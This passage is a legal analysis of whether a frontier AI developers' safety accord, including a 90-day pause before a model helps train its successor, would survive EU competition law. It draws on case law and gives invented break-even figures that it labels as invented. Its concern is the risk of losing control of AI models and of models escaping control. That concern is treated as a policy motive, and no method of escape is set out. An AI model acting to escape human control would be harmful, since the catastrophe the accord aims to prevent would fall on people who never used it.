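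Her reported view has a plausible basis. Customers can leave a supplier whose models misbehave, and rivals have a reason to expose one another's faults. When a market has several different models, the same defect is also less likely to affect all of it. If competition works this way, a shared waiting period might weaken an existing safeguard.

That reasoning is convincing for faults that customers notice and suffer from, but much less so for loss of control, where most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Customers may even reward a company for skipping a precaution if that gets them a better model sooner. A US court might refuse to hear this argument at all. Felstead recalls that the Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition endangered public safety. The EU public-interest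 test leaves more room for it, but the signatories would have to show that competition fails to control this particular risk, which is harder than showing that the risk exists.

### What coverage and verification a court might expect

If no one can tell whether the signatories are waiting, each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. Drug testers can take a sample from an athlete, but it is hard to see from outside a company whether one model helped to train another. The July letter would also count against the developers, because its signatories, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. The developers could answer that Rule 3 is narrower. An auditor would need to know only which models had access to a training project, and could compare access logs, code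 records and interviews with staff. But the developers would have to show that such an audit works, since a company could falsify its logs.

No EU institution is ready to verify an accord for its signatories. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU supports a plan for an international organisation to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the plan, and 20 more countries have signed up. Such a body might one day verify an accord. For now, the accord's signatories would probably have to hire an independent auditor and give it access to all of them on the same terms.

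Developers should also agree on penalties. In CONI, a July 2026 case on the bans that Italian football authorities imposed on two former Juventus directors, the CJEU told the national court to check for a coherent and comprehensive system of sanctions, according to White & Case. That was a free movement case, but a judge could reasonably ask the same of a safety accord. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for defection are also what prove that an illegal agreement exists under American law. Lawyers for European developers face the same dilemma, because a vague understanding is harder for an authority to prove, but a court is unlikely to find it suitable for achieving its aim.

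No CJEU judgment sets a minimum share of an industry that a private safety rule must cover. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause are that several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, take part, that each can verify that the others have stopped, and that there are clear rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. A court need not require all of this for a 90-day wait, because partly reducing a very grave risk is still a benefit. It could reasonably expect the accord to include most developers that can already train a model above the threshold, and to provide for a review if a developer outside the accord reaches that threshold.

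As drafted, Rule 3 would probably fail the suitability test even if Meta signed, because a signatory may use a model it knows to be faulty after the 90 days. The signatories would have a good argument that the rule is suitable, despite the developers who stay out, if they required testing during the wait, barred any model with an unresolved serious fault from training, closed the loophole for one another's models and accepted outside audits.

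## Could a less restrictive measure work as well?

Even if the signatories repair Rule 3 in these ways and a court accepts that the wait can reduce the risk of losing control of a model, a challenger can argue that a milder measure would reduce the risk just as much. The outcome then depends on the necessity test the CJEU used in Tondela, under which no other measure may be "equally effective for that purpose while being less restrictive of competition".

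An alternative defeats the agreement at this stage only if it restricts competition less and protects people equally well. If it restricts competition less but also protects people less well, a court may still return to it when weighing the harm to competition.

### Making the comparison

The CJEU left the comparison in Tondela to the Portuguese court, which had already doubted that the clubs' no-hire pact was necessary. The facts are simple enough to show how a judge might go about it:

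1. Fix the level of protection. The clubs wanted squads to stay roughly the same until the delayed season was over.
2. List the alternatives. The league could have let clubs hire anyone but barred new signings from playing in the ten remaining fixtures. The CJEU has accepted time limits on transfers during a competition in principle.
3. Compare effectiveness. A ban on fielding new signings would have stopped rich clubs from strengthening their own teams. It would not have stopped them from hiring a rival's best striker and leaving him in the stands.
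4. Compare the restriction. Players who had left their clubs could have signed new contracts at once, so the alternative would have restricted hiring much less.

This alternative fails because it would have been less effective than the pact. A challenger could improve it by also letting a club that lost a player sign a replacement, since the formula doesn't prevent a court from treating several measures as one alternative. But the CJEU noted that clubs in financial difficulty might have lacked the money to sign anyone. Whether the improved version would have worked as well as the pact depends on the finances of Portuguese clubs in 2020, and a dispute about AI rules could depend on equally specific facts.

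### Three safety arguments that failed

The CJEU's *API v Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti* (2014) concerned minimum charges for road haulage in Italy. Eight of the ten members of the Osservatorio, the body that set them, represented associations of hauliers and their customers. In November 2011 it published tables of minimum operating costs, and customers could not lawfully pay less. For example, the minimum was €0.909 per kilometre for a vehicle of up to 3.5 tonnes on a journey of 101 to 150 kilometres. The theory was that hauliers earning less could not afford to meet their legal safety duties.

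The Court gave two reasons why the charges went further than necessary. Hauliers had no opportunity to prove that they obeyed every safety rule despite charging less. And the EU already had rules aimed directly at road safety, including limits on weekly working time, compulsory breaks and roadworthiness tests, which the Court considered more effective and less restrictive. The Court said that "rigorous compliance" with these rules could ensure an appropriate level of safety, but did not examine how well hauliers complied.

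API is an imperfect precedent for AI developers. The Court had already found the charges unsuitable, so its remarks on necessity were an additional ground. It also left open whether the public-interest test can cover a price agreement. Still, both of the Court's reasons on necessity transfer easily to a safety accord, and the first is a problem for Rule 3.

The safety argument was much stronger in the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019). Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's main-line railway, required firms that sent workers or machinery onto its tracks to pass a check of their competence and management systems. It accepted only one scheme, RISQS, run by the rail industry's non-profit safety board. Achilles, which had operated RISQS until 2018, wanted to offer a competing check.

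Nobody disputed that such checks make the railway safer. Network Rail's witnesses pointed to an accident at Tebay in 2004, when a runaway trailer without working brakes killed four railway workers. An earlier scheme had audited the trailer's operator but not the trailer itself. The Tribunal accepted that confusion about such checks can compromise safety. Network Rail also argued, in terms AI developers would recognise, that if suppliers could choose among schemes, they would go to the most lenient one, and the schemes would lower their standards to attract them.

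The Tribunal replied that Network Rail could hold every scheme to the same published standards and monitor it, so that all schemes would meet the required level of safety even if their judgments differed. It cited the CJEU's 2013 ruling on compulsory training for Portuguese accountants, whose association could have protected quality by monitoring other training bodies instead of excluding them. It also noted that construction and the Norwegian oil and gas industry already had competing schemes.

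Two features of this reasoning matter for the comparison. First, the Tribunal treated the level of protection as a minimum that every scheme had to meet. One witness argued that eliminating a hazard is better than managing it, but the Tribunal found such general statements of little help and looked for specific, practical consequences. Second, it insisted on a realistic alternative. Network Rail's witnesses imagined 15 to 20 competing schemes, but the Tribunal expected only Achilles to enter. It left open whether a cap on the number of schemes could be justified if many more entered.

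In its May 2018 correspondence refusing to recognise other schemes, Network Rail gave efficiency as the reason and did not mention safety. The Tribunal found this silence somewhat at odds with Network Rail's later safety argument, but did not think Network Rail had invented that argument for the trial.

The Tribunal applied a stricter test than Tondela, because it asked whether the safety aims would be *impossible* to achieve without the exclusive scheme. If the alternative were workable but worse, an agreement could fail that test and still pass the EU one. Network Rail would probably have lost under either test, since the Tribunal was not persuaded that standards would suffer at all. No higher court reviewed this part of the decision, as Network Rail appealed on other grounds. It lost in the Court of Appeal's *Network Rail Infrastructure Limited v Achilles Information Limited* (2020), where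 one judge stressed that the appeal had been "about competition, not about safety". Achilles then pursued damages, which led to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Achilles v Network Rail* (2022).

The third case is the Court of First Instance's *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). Hilti made nail guns, and two smaller companies sold nails that fitted them. The guns also needed cartridge strips, which Hilti sold only to customers who bought its nails too. The Commission fined Hilti 6 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for abusing a dominant position. Hilti responded that the rival nails were unsafe, and produced laboratory reports and legal opinions on its duty of care.

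The court rejected this defence mainly because Hilti had never asked the British authorities to act. Hilti said it had not complained because a complaint would have hurt its rivals more than its own conduct did, but the court was not convinced. If the authorities had agreed with Hilti, they could have banned the use of the nails in its guns without infringing anyone's legitimate rights. If they had disagreed, Hilti would have found it very hard to persist with its allegations. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, so it was "clearly not the task" of a dominant company to remove such products on its own initiative.

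Hilti concerned how one dominant company treated its rivals' products, under a different treaty article. It is therefore strongest as a precedent against Rule 4, the refusal to deal with developers who do not sign. Rules 1 and 3 restrict the signatories' own models, just as Hilti was always free to restrict its own nails. Even so, a judge could reasonably ask developers why they had not gone to the authorities first.

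### Alternatives to Rules 1 and 3

Several of the possible alternatives are themselves forms of cooperation. *AI & Antitrust* (Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen ways for AI companies to cooperate and the problems each might raise under EU competition law. Some could start immediately, such as exchanging information, monitoring one another and setting common standards. Others would apply only when AI is more advanced. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would share out extremely large profits from AI. The Assist Clause comes from OpenAI's charter, where OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building highly advanced AI first, and to help it instead.

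Hua and Belfield conclude that such cooperation should not raise serious competition concerns if companies structure it carefully. This helps the case for Rule 1, but a challenger to Rule 3 could cite the same article for less restrictive alternatives. However, the article also includes the Assist Clause, which could take a leading developer out of the market altogether, whereas Rule 3 holds it back for 90 days. A measure that one company adopts alone can therefore restrict competition more than a joint rule.

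The table sets five alternatives against the two rules, taking Rule 3 in its repaired form.

| Alternative | Against Rule 1 (shared tests, incident reports) | Against Rule 3 (wait before training a successor) |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own safety policy | Milder, but misses what other companies have learned | Milder, but works only if companies would wait without an agreement |
| Sharing test results without agreeing on conduct | Slightly milder, but companies could keep back the worst results | Milder, with the same doubt about whether anyone would wait |
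| Independent evaluators | Milder and possibly more effective | Milder, but an evaluator can find a fault without being able to stop training |
| AI Act duties enforced by the AI Office | Milder, but other developers may not receive the warnings | Milder, but may not reach models used only inside a company |
| Asking the state to legislate | Could reach more companies, but only later | Could reach more companies, but only later, and a statutory wait would not be milder |

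### Rule 1: sharing tests and incident reports

A developer cannot learn from its own tests what went wrong at another company. Companies could voluntarily publish reports of their incidents, but a detailed account of a break-in may help someone repeat it, and a company that is the only one to publish looks worse than its rivals.

Voluntary exchange is a closer substitute. Rule 1 leaves each signatory free to decide what to do about the results, so it adds only a duty to test and report. The signatories would say they need the duty because a company is most tempted to stay silent when the news is worst. This is plausible, and they may be able to check it against the records of cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had been under way for several weeks by mid-September 2026. If the companies freely reported their most serious incidents during that time, the case for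 a duty is weak.

A challenger's best alternative to Rule 1 is to have signatories report to an independent body. As drafted, the rule has them send reports to one another, so each company sees its rivals' unedited reports. An independent body could remove commercial details and pass on only the warning. It could also warn companies outside the accord, such as Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 break-in, which would probably have received nothing under Rule 1.

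The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could in principle play this role. It already receives the incident reports that Article 55 of the AI Act requires, but the article does not oblige it to pass them on to other developers. Unless it does so promptly, its reporting system is less effective than an exchange among companies whose similar models might have the same fault.

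Rule 1 would therefore have good prospects if the signatories sent their reports through an independent body and let any qualified evaluator run the shared tests. If they allowed only an evaluator they had chosen, they would repeat Network Rail's mistake. The common standard is easier to defend, since the Competition Appeal Tribunal proposed common standards and monitoring as the less restrictive alternative.

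### Rule 3: would companies wait without an agreement?

The fixed 90-day period is an obvious weakness. A signatory whose model passes every test by day 30 must wait another 60 days, just as an Italian haulier with a perfect safety record had to charge the minimum rate. The signatories could instead end the wait once the developer has completed the agreed tests and no serious fault remains. That would restrict the developers of sound models less and, if the tests are good, protect people equally well. To defend a fixed minimum, the signatories would need evidence that some serious faults appear only after prolonged use, and that they take about 90 days to appear.

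Even with a flexible wait, a challenger can ask why the companies need an agreement when each could adopt the same policy independently. The signatories answer that a developer that holds back alone loses time and customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Each developer might therefore go ahead even if it would prefer that all of them wait.

This argument assumes that developers face incentives like these, shown with invented scores. If two developers both wait, each scores 3. If neither waits, each scores 2. If only one waits, it scores 0 and the other scores 4. Going ahead therefore earns a developer 4 instead of 3 if the other waits, and 2 instead of 0 if the other goes ahead. Both go ahead and score 2, although they would each have scored 3 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Unilateral policies do not solve it, and neither does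 an agreement that nobody can enforce, so the signatories also need the audits and penalties that made Rule 3 more suitable.

If going ahead while the other waits is instead worth only 2.5, because the developer in front shares the danger it creates by rushing, each developer will wait as long as it expects the other to. They then need reassurance more than a binding promise, and published policies checked by independent auditors might provide it. The chief executives' statements of September 2026 fit either set of scores, since a company in either position could sincerely say it would like everyone to slow down.

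Published policies with independent auditors are probably the strongest alternative to Rule 3. However, if each developer announces that it will wait provided the others do, and they all then wait, an authority may regard the announcements as a concerted practice. The American subscribers who sued in September base their case on executives' public statements and press reports. Linked announcements might therefore be no less restrictive than an open agreement, and they would be harder to supervise. The alternative is clearly less restrictive only if each company commits itself regardless of what its rivals do, and the signatories say companies will not do this.

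To prove that, the signatories would need more than statements from their own executives. Useful evidence would include:

- internal records of a developer cutting tests short because a rival was about to release a model;
- figures on the customers, revenue or staff that a developer lost when it delayed alone;
- safety policies that let a company relax its safeguards if competitors go ahead without them.

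The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This suggests that rivals' conduct can affect a company's precautions. It does not show that OpenAI ever used the clause, and a company could also write one to keep its options open.

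A challenger could argue that developers already restrain themselves unilaterally. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model without any agreement with its rivals. But it was responding to a break-in that had already happened, and Rule 3 is meant to hold back models before they do any harm. A challenger could also quote Hua and Belfield, who call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" and warn that companies which fall short can suffer severe commercial harm, citing the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. But they expressly did not set out to survey companies' incentives to cooperate. Customers could also react to Cambridge Analytica because they heard about it, while they may never hear that a developer used a poorly tested model to train the next one.

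Network Rail's similar argument about lenient schemes failed because Network Rail controlled access to the tracks and could impose a standard on everyone. No company has such control over frontier training, so the developers' argument is stronger in principle, but they would still need the evidence that Network Rail lacked. They would also have to show that waiting alone does not work, not just that it costs money. If a developer could wait alone and lose only a small share of its sales, a court might well conclude that it should.

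### What the critics of an exemption add

The objections to an American antitrust exemption would also be relevant to a European court. Andrew Ferguson has doubts about companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. A challenger could draw on those doubts to argue that an agreement is unnecessary, because if regulation would work, the companies should campaign for that instead. The signatories can answer that an agreement could cover the period before a law takes effect. For that answer to be credible, the agreement would have to state that each rule ends when binding law covers the same risk equally well.

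The Trump administration's complaint about "moat-digging" would be stronger against Rule 1 if only signatories could use the shared tests or receive safety warnings. Opening both to every developer would cost little and make the accord less restrictive. It would also make the accord more effective, since an outsider that receives a warning can fix its own model.

Mark Zuckerberg argues that competition already makes labs careful. This argument can defeat Rule 3 only if companies actually wait when their test results warrant it, so the dispute again depends on the evidence about competitive pressure.

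### When public rules are slow or incomplete

The AI Act is the less restrictive alternative a European judge is most likely to raise. In API, the CJEU treated existing legislation as fully effective because it assumed companies would obey it. On that approach, the signatories cannot dismiss a duty under the Act as an alternative merely because the AI Office is short of staff or slow to enforce it. They could comply with the duty themselves and report rivals that do not.

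A legal duty is not an equally effective alternative, however, if it does not cover the same risk. The rules in API dealt with tired drivers and unsafe vehicles, which directly cause the accidents that the minimum charges were supposed to prevent. The AI Act matches Rule 3 less closely. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the market, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. A developer that keeps a new model in-house and uses it to train a successor may fall within that exclusion, although lawyers can argue about how far it extends, particularly once the developer sells the successor. As long as this gap exists, the Act is not an equally effective alternative to Rule 3.

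A challenger might reply that EU legislators considered the dangers of frontier models and deliberately chose duties to assess and reduce risk, without a compulsory wait. But a legal minimum does not usually forbid companies to do more, and the legislators' silence on waiting is weak evidence that they thought it pointless.

Legislation that does not yet exist is harder to count as an alternative. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no specific duties for general-purpose models. Those duties were added later and began to apply in August 2025. A law that takes four years to apply cannot prevent a loss of control in the meantime, so it is not equally effective. It may not be less restrictive either, because a waiting period set by law would bind every developer on the market, including those that would never have signed the accord, and would leave less competition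 than the accord does.

Hilti does not fit the necessity formula very well, because a government ban on the rival nails would have restricted competition at least as much as Hilti's own tactics. The Court of First Instance preferred that route because a public authority would have made the decision after examining the evidence. A developer that lobbied against a statutory wait could also hardly justify a private agreement by arguing that the law was too slow to require the wait.

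The signatories can reduce the problem by approaching the Commission before they adopt Rule 3. They could present their evidence, ask whether the AI Office can deal with the risk under its existing powers, and request legislation if it cannot. If the Commission confirmed the gap and could not close it soon, they would have a good argument that no public measure would currently work as well. If it explained why existing duties were enough, they would find it as hard to justify going ahead as Hilti would have if the British authorities had refused to act.

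## Weighing the harm to competition, and the stricter route of Article 101(3)

An agreement can be the least restrictive way to prevent a harm and still restrict competition too much. To assess necessity, a court compares the rule with other measures. Under strict proportionality, the last part of the public-interest test, it compares the rule with having no rule at all, and considers how much competition would be lost and whether the objective justifies that loss. In ROGON, the CJEU ruled out effects on competition that are "disproportionate having regard to the public interest" in the objective, "in particular by eliminating all competition".

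The words "in particular" mean that an agreement can fail even if it leaves some competition on the market, because the loss of competition may be too great for what the agreement achieves. An agreement that eliminates all competition fails however good its purpose. The CJEU has said little about how to judge whether a partial loss is too great. It said in ROGON that the answer depends on the nature of the objective. Preventing mass deaths should therefore justify a greater loss of competition than keeping players' agents honest. But the court left the weighing to the national courts in both of its 2026 football judgments and gave no worked example in either.

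### What competition remains

A court would first have to decide which market to examine. Hua and Belfield explain that a product market consists of everything that enough customers regard as interchangeable, and that this is hard to settle for AI because products change quickly and some do not exist yet. The signatories of the example accord might be almost the only sellers in a market for the most capable models, but they would face many smaller rivals in a wider market for AI assistants. They would argue for the wider market, but the narrower one seems more realistic for Rules 2 and 3, which concern models that few companies can build.

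Rule 1, on shared tests and incident reports, leaves nearly all competition in place. Signatories still set their own prices, choose their own products and train new models when they like. They can no longer gain an advantage by testing less than their rivals, or keep a serious fault secret.

Rule 2 also does not restrict prices or affect models below the threshold. Above the threshold, signatories can compete to meet the agreed safeguards sooner or more cheaply. Customers lose the option of buying a dangerous model without safeguards. Some would miss that option, because safeguards can also block harmless requests, but a court is unlikely to value it highly.

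Rule 3 restricts competition more. During the 90 days, the signatories can still cut prices, launch products based on existing models, do research below the threshold, and work on the next system with their staff and older models. But they cannot compete on how soon their best model starts to improve its successor. If AI does a growing share of AI research, that is an important part of the competition between them. However, the rule only suspends it, and developers outside the accord can use the time to catch up. Customers who want faster progress can also buy from those developers.

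Rule 4 undermines that defence. Competition from outsiders makes Rule 3 tolerable, and Rule 4's refusal to deal makes it harder for them to operate. Even if a court examined the two rules separately, it could hardly count that competition in favour of Rule 3 when Rule 4 suppresses it.

The length of the wait also matters. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, argues that competitors cannot be trusted to choose the best amount of innovation, because they will choose the most profitable amount, which is almost certainly much lower. He is writing about American law and concedes that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome the courts' hostility to such agreements. But the incentive is the same in Europe. A common delay lets each signatory earn money from its current model for longer before a rival's better one replaces it. A judge therefore has reason to be suspicious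 of a waiting period that the signatories chose themselves.

### A break-even example

Huamani reports that the subscribers suing in California complain that a joint slowdown gives them less for their money, but do not object to a company slowing down on its own. One could try to quantify the harm to subscribers and compare it with the harm that the delay might prevent.

Suppose that 100 million people in the EU use frontier models and that the next generation would be worth €20 a month more to each of them than the current one. A 90-day delay then costs them about €60 each, or €6 billion in total. Suppose also that losing control of a model would cause a catastrophe costing €10 trillion. The delay then breaks even if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points (€6 billion divided by €10 trillion), for example from 1 per cent to 0.94 per cent.

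All of these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table gives the reduction in probability, in percentage points, at which the delay breaks even.

| Cost of the delay to users | Catastrophe costs €1 trillion | Catastrophe costs €10 trillion | Catastrophe costs €100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| €6 billion | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| €60 billion | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

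The highest figure is 3,000 times the lowest. The delay can also cost more than it first appears, because Rule 3 applies again to each new model above the threshold. If the developers never make up the lost time, the first successor arrives 90 days late, the second 180 days late and the third 270 days late. If each would have been worth the same extra €20 a month to each user, users lose €6 billion, then €12 billion, then €18 billion. The total is €36 billion, twice what one would get by multiplying the first loss by three, and the break-even reduction rises to 0.36 percentage points. Some of the losses may not be financial. For example, people could die if the delay meant that researchers found a medicine later.

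### Why courts do not decide this way

None of the CJEU judgments that apply the public-interest test assigns a monetary value to each side and compares the totals. One practical reason is that nobody can measure a change of 0.06 percentage points in the probability of something that has never happened. Even the direction of the change may be in doubt. If a challenger argued that the wait would *raise* the probability by 0.06 points, because a reckless outsider would take the lead, the same calculation would weigh against the rule as heavily as it had weighed in its favour. When the harm is this large, guesses about small changes in probability outweigh everything else in the case, including the evidence on prices and products that competition courts know how to examine.

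A large enough catastrophe would also justify almost any restriction that could be linked to it. The signatories could fix their prices and promise to spend the extra money on safety research. If that cost users €20 billion, it would break even by lowering the probability of a €10 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A merger of all the developers into one company could be justified in the same way, since a company without rivals has nobody to race against. If the possible harm is human extinction, the required reduction in probability becomes negligible. However, EU law does not allow a public-interest defence of price fixing, and it treats the elimination of all competition as disproportionate, so the CJEU cannot have in mind an approach that could justify both.

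The gravity of a catastrophe still counts, but only after the signatories have proved that a rule reduces the risk and that no milder rule would do so equally well. The break-even figure can then help a judge see how much the rule must achieve. The signatories would not have to show that a single 90-day wait greatly reduces the risk, and a court that accepted their evidence on the earlier questions would probably accept the loss to users as well. An open-ended series of waits would be harder to defend, but the signatories could strengthen their case by limiting the total delay in any year, or by ending the rule after a fixed period unless an independent review supports renewing it.

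### Refusing to deal with outsiders

Rule 4 is the most likely to fail at this stage. The signatories would begin with ROGON, where the CJEU said that effects on outsiders do not by themselves make a rule disproportionate, partly because they do not by themselves eliminate all competition on the outsiders' market. That reasoning helps the signatories, but it also requires a court to examine how the refusal would affect that market.

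As drafted, the rule covers every developer that has not signed, however harmless its models. A start-up might, for example, pay for access to a signatory's model, use it in a tool for lawyers and train a small model of its own that falls far below the capability threshold. Cutting off the start-up would damage its business without making anyone safer, and would pressure it to join an agreement that has no bearing on what it does. The damage would be worse if a signatory also ran a cloud business, as Google does, and refused to rent the start-up computers. New companies often depend on established ones in this way, so the rule could stop a future competitor before it had a product to sell.

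Many safeguards for dangerous models work only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can monitor users and close accounts. If Rule 2 required such safeguards, an open-weight developer with a model above the threshold could not comply even if it wanted to sign. The signatories might reply that this is why such a model is dangerous, and that would be a reasonable argument above the threshold. Below it, freely available models mainly give customers a cheap alternative and limit what the signatories can charge. Rule 4 could therefore weaken price competition, which the other three rules do not affect.

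The German football federation's rules were easier to defend in this respect. They governed the service that agents supplied to clubs and players, and an agent who accepted them could keep working. Rule 4, by contrast, makes ordinary trade depend on how an outsider conducts research that may be unrelated to that trade.

American law on technical standards offers a better model for the rule. Hovenkamp contrasts two cases. In Eliason, a court upheld an organisation's standards for commercial refrigerators, which gave manufacturers objectively reasonable requirements to meet. The court said that a rejected manufacturer had to prove either discrimination or conduct that was manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable. In Allied Tube, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires arranged for members of a fire-safety association to vote against plastic tubing, whatever its merits. By controlling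 the vote, they used the safety standard to keep a good product off the market. The association later reversed itself under threat of antitrust action, and builders now use plastic tubing widely.

The signatories could apply this distinction by refusing dangerous models instead of refusing developers. They would agree not to use or distribute any model above the threshold that fails the shared tests, whoever made it, and let outsiders take those tests on the same terms. A start-up with a small model would be unaffected, and an open-weight developer could try to show that its model is safe. That version might be proportionate. The existing Rule 4 probably is not, even if some outsiders survived it. Rule 4 would also be awkward to defend before the Commission. According to the European Commission (2026), Teresa Ribera told a conference in New York on 17 September that antitrust enforcement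 had long been "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable".

### Article 101(3) and restrictions by object

If a court finds that a rule restricts competition by object, it does not carry out this weighing. In Tondela, the CJEU explained that the harm such conduct does to users and consumers is "too great for it to be regarded as justified and proportionate". The parties can then rely only on Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement that meets four conditions.

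Wolters Kluwer's *Changing the law without admitting it* describes how this affected Lithuanian notaries who had agreed how to calculate their fees. The notaries said they wanted to treat clients equally and fill a gap in the regulations. In January 2024 the CJEU indicated that the arrangement was probably price fixing, in which case those aims could not justify it. According to the post, the Court has openly called Article 101(3) the more stringent route. The post also suggests that some of its judges may have come to see the public-interest test as an unprincipled and unpredictable way around competition law.

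Article 101(3) is available for restrictions by effect as well as by object, so the parties can fall back on it for every rule of the accord. They must prove all four of its conditions. Hua and Belfield warn that a restriction by object can meet these conditions in theory but rarely does so easily.

Under Article 101(3), the agreement must first improve the production or distribution of goods or promote technical or economic progress. Hua and Belfield explain that the parties must show what the gain is, how the agreement causes it, how likely and large it is, and when it will arrive. The public-interest test is easier to meet on this point, because any legitimate public aim is enough if the rule can achieve it. Rule 3 is at a disadvantage under Article 101(3) because it slows technical progress. The signatories would have to argue that a model less likely to escape control is a better product,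 and that a safer path to the next model also counts as progress.

They could cite a 1999 decision in which the Commission exempted an agreement between washing machine manufacturers. The manufacturers, who had more than 90 per cent of European sales, promised to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the electricity saved and the pollution avoided as benefits. Rule 2 resembles that agreement fairly closely, because it also keeps products with a harmful feature off the market and leaves companies free to compete with better ones. Rule 3 resembles it less, because the manufacturers did not agree to delay their next machines.

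### Is an avoided catastrophe a benefit to consumers?

The second condition of Article 101(3) is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. The benefit must reach the users of the products that the agreement restricts and make up for what they lose. A court applying the public-interest test need not ask whether the people who benefit are the ones the agreement harms.

Hua and Belfield assume that safety improvements can count as benefits if they outweigh effects such as higher prices or lower output. It is less clear that preventing a catastrophe benefits *users*. They would not notice that it had been prevented, and most of the people saved might never have used a frontier model. In the washing machine decision, the Commission estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, and said that this gave consumers a fair share even if individual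 buyers gained nothing. If that reasoning still held, the signatories would have a strong argument.

The Commission has since become more cautious. Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society count only if the consumers in the affected market largely overlap with the people who benefit, and if those consumers' share of the benefit compensates them for the harm. The guidelines give the example of drivers who buy cleaner fuel and also breathe the cleaner air. In MasterCard (2014), the CJEU likewise held that benefits to cardholders could not on their own make up for the harm to shops that paid the card fees.

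AI users are among the potential victims of a catastrophe, but only their own share of the benefit would count. Suppose the €10 trillion loss would fall evenly on the EU's 450 million inhabitants. The 100 million users' share would be about €2.2 trillion, so to compensate them for a €6 billion delay, a rule would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.27 percentage points instead of 0.06. On these invented figures, the stricter route requires a rule to be four and a half times as effective.

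Avoiding a catastrophe can probably count as a benefit to consumers, but the signatories would need better evidence of the catastrophe's probability than under the public-interest test. UK law may be moving towards a broader view. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, said in 2023 that for agreements to fight climate change it would count the benefits to all UK consumers, including those outside the affected market. Like climate change, an AI catastrophe would harm people whatever they bought, but the CMA limited this approach to climate change.

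### Indispensability and remaining competition

The third condition, indispensability, is close to the necessity test. Hua and Belfield note that the parties must explain, for example, why each company could not achieve the same benefits alone, so the arguments about independent auditors and unilateral waiting would apply almost unchanged. The one difference is that the restriction must be indispensable to the benefits proved under the first two conditions. A signatory could not defend the length of the wait by citing a risk it had failed to substantiate under those conditions.

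Under the fourth condition of Article 101(3), the agreement must not enable the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. This is stricter than the public-interest test, which refers to eliminating *all* competition. An agreement fails the Article 101(3) condition even if it only makes eliminating competition possible, and only for a substantial part of the products. According to Hua and Belfield, the Commission considers whether existing competitors have the capacity and incentive to compete, and whether new ones could realistically enter on a significant scale.

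Rule 3 faces another difficulty under the Commission's 2004 guidelines on the exemption. An agreement cannot meet the fourth condition if it eliminates one of the most important forms of competition, such as innovation. The washing machine manufacturers had nearly the whole market but still competed on price, design and performance. Signatories of Rule 3 would also compete on price, but the rule suspends part of their competition on innovation, which may matter more to their customers. They could answer that a 90-day suspension does not eliminate that competition. This is reasonable for a single wait while outsiders are active, but less so if the waits accumulate or if Rule 4 keeps outsiders small.

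A repaired Rule 3 could therefore fail under Article 101(3) even if it would pass the public-interest test. Rule 2 has a better chance, because the comparison with washing machines is close. Rule 4 has almost no chance, since it produces no clear benefit for users and is designed to weaken the companies whose presence the fourth condition protects.

### Asking the authorities first

Hua and Belfield note that fines for a mistake can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and that damages claims can exceed the fine. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation between AI developers, including joint safety testing. He writes about American law, but European developers have the same reason to want to know in advance whether their cooperation is lawful.

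Since 2004, companies have had to assess their own agreements instead of applying for an exemption. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions that year, and that the only soft safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability. She concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant, which is slightly too strong. Article 10 of the regulation that abolished individual exemptions allows the Commission, on its own initiative, to declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires it. National courts could not contradict such a decision, although the EU courts could annul it. But companies cannot demand one, and the Commission seems never to have used the power.

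Informal guidance is more realistic. Companies can ask the Commission for a guidance letter on a new or unresolved question about Article 101. They would need a fairly advanced draft of their agreement, since the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. A favourable letter would make a fine very unlikely for companies that kept to what they had described. The letter would not bind courts, so subscribers or excluded competitors could still sue.

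The Commission took a long time to start using this procedure. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* reports that the Commission first used it formally when it reassured two groups of competitors, one buying port equipment and the other negotiating licences for car technology. Both projects were open and voluntary, as is Rule 1 if outsiders can join the tests, but Rule 4 is not. The Commission can act faster in an emergency. In April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic, it sent the trade association Medicines for Europe a letter approving cooperation to prevent shortages of hospital medicines.

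In the UK, the CMA can issue a short opinion on an agreement between competitors that raises a new question of general interest. It also invites companies to discuss environmental agreements with it informally, though not agreements on AI safety. In 2023, for example, it gave guidance on a Fairtrade Foundation plan for supermarkets to commit long-term to buying Fairtrade goods.

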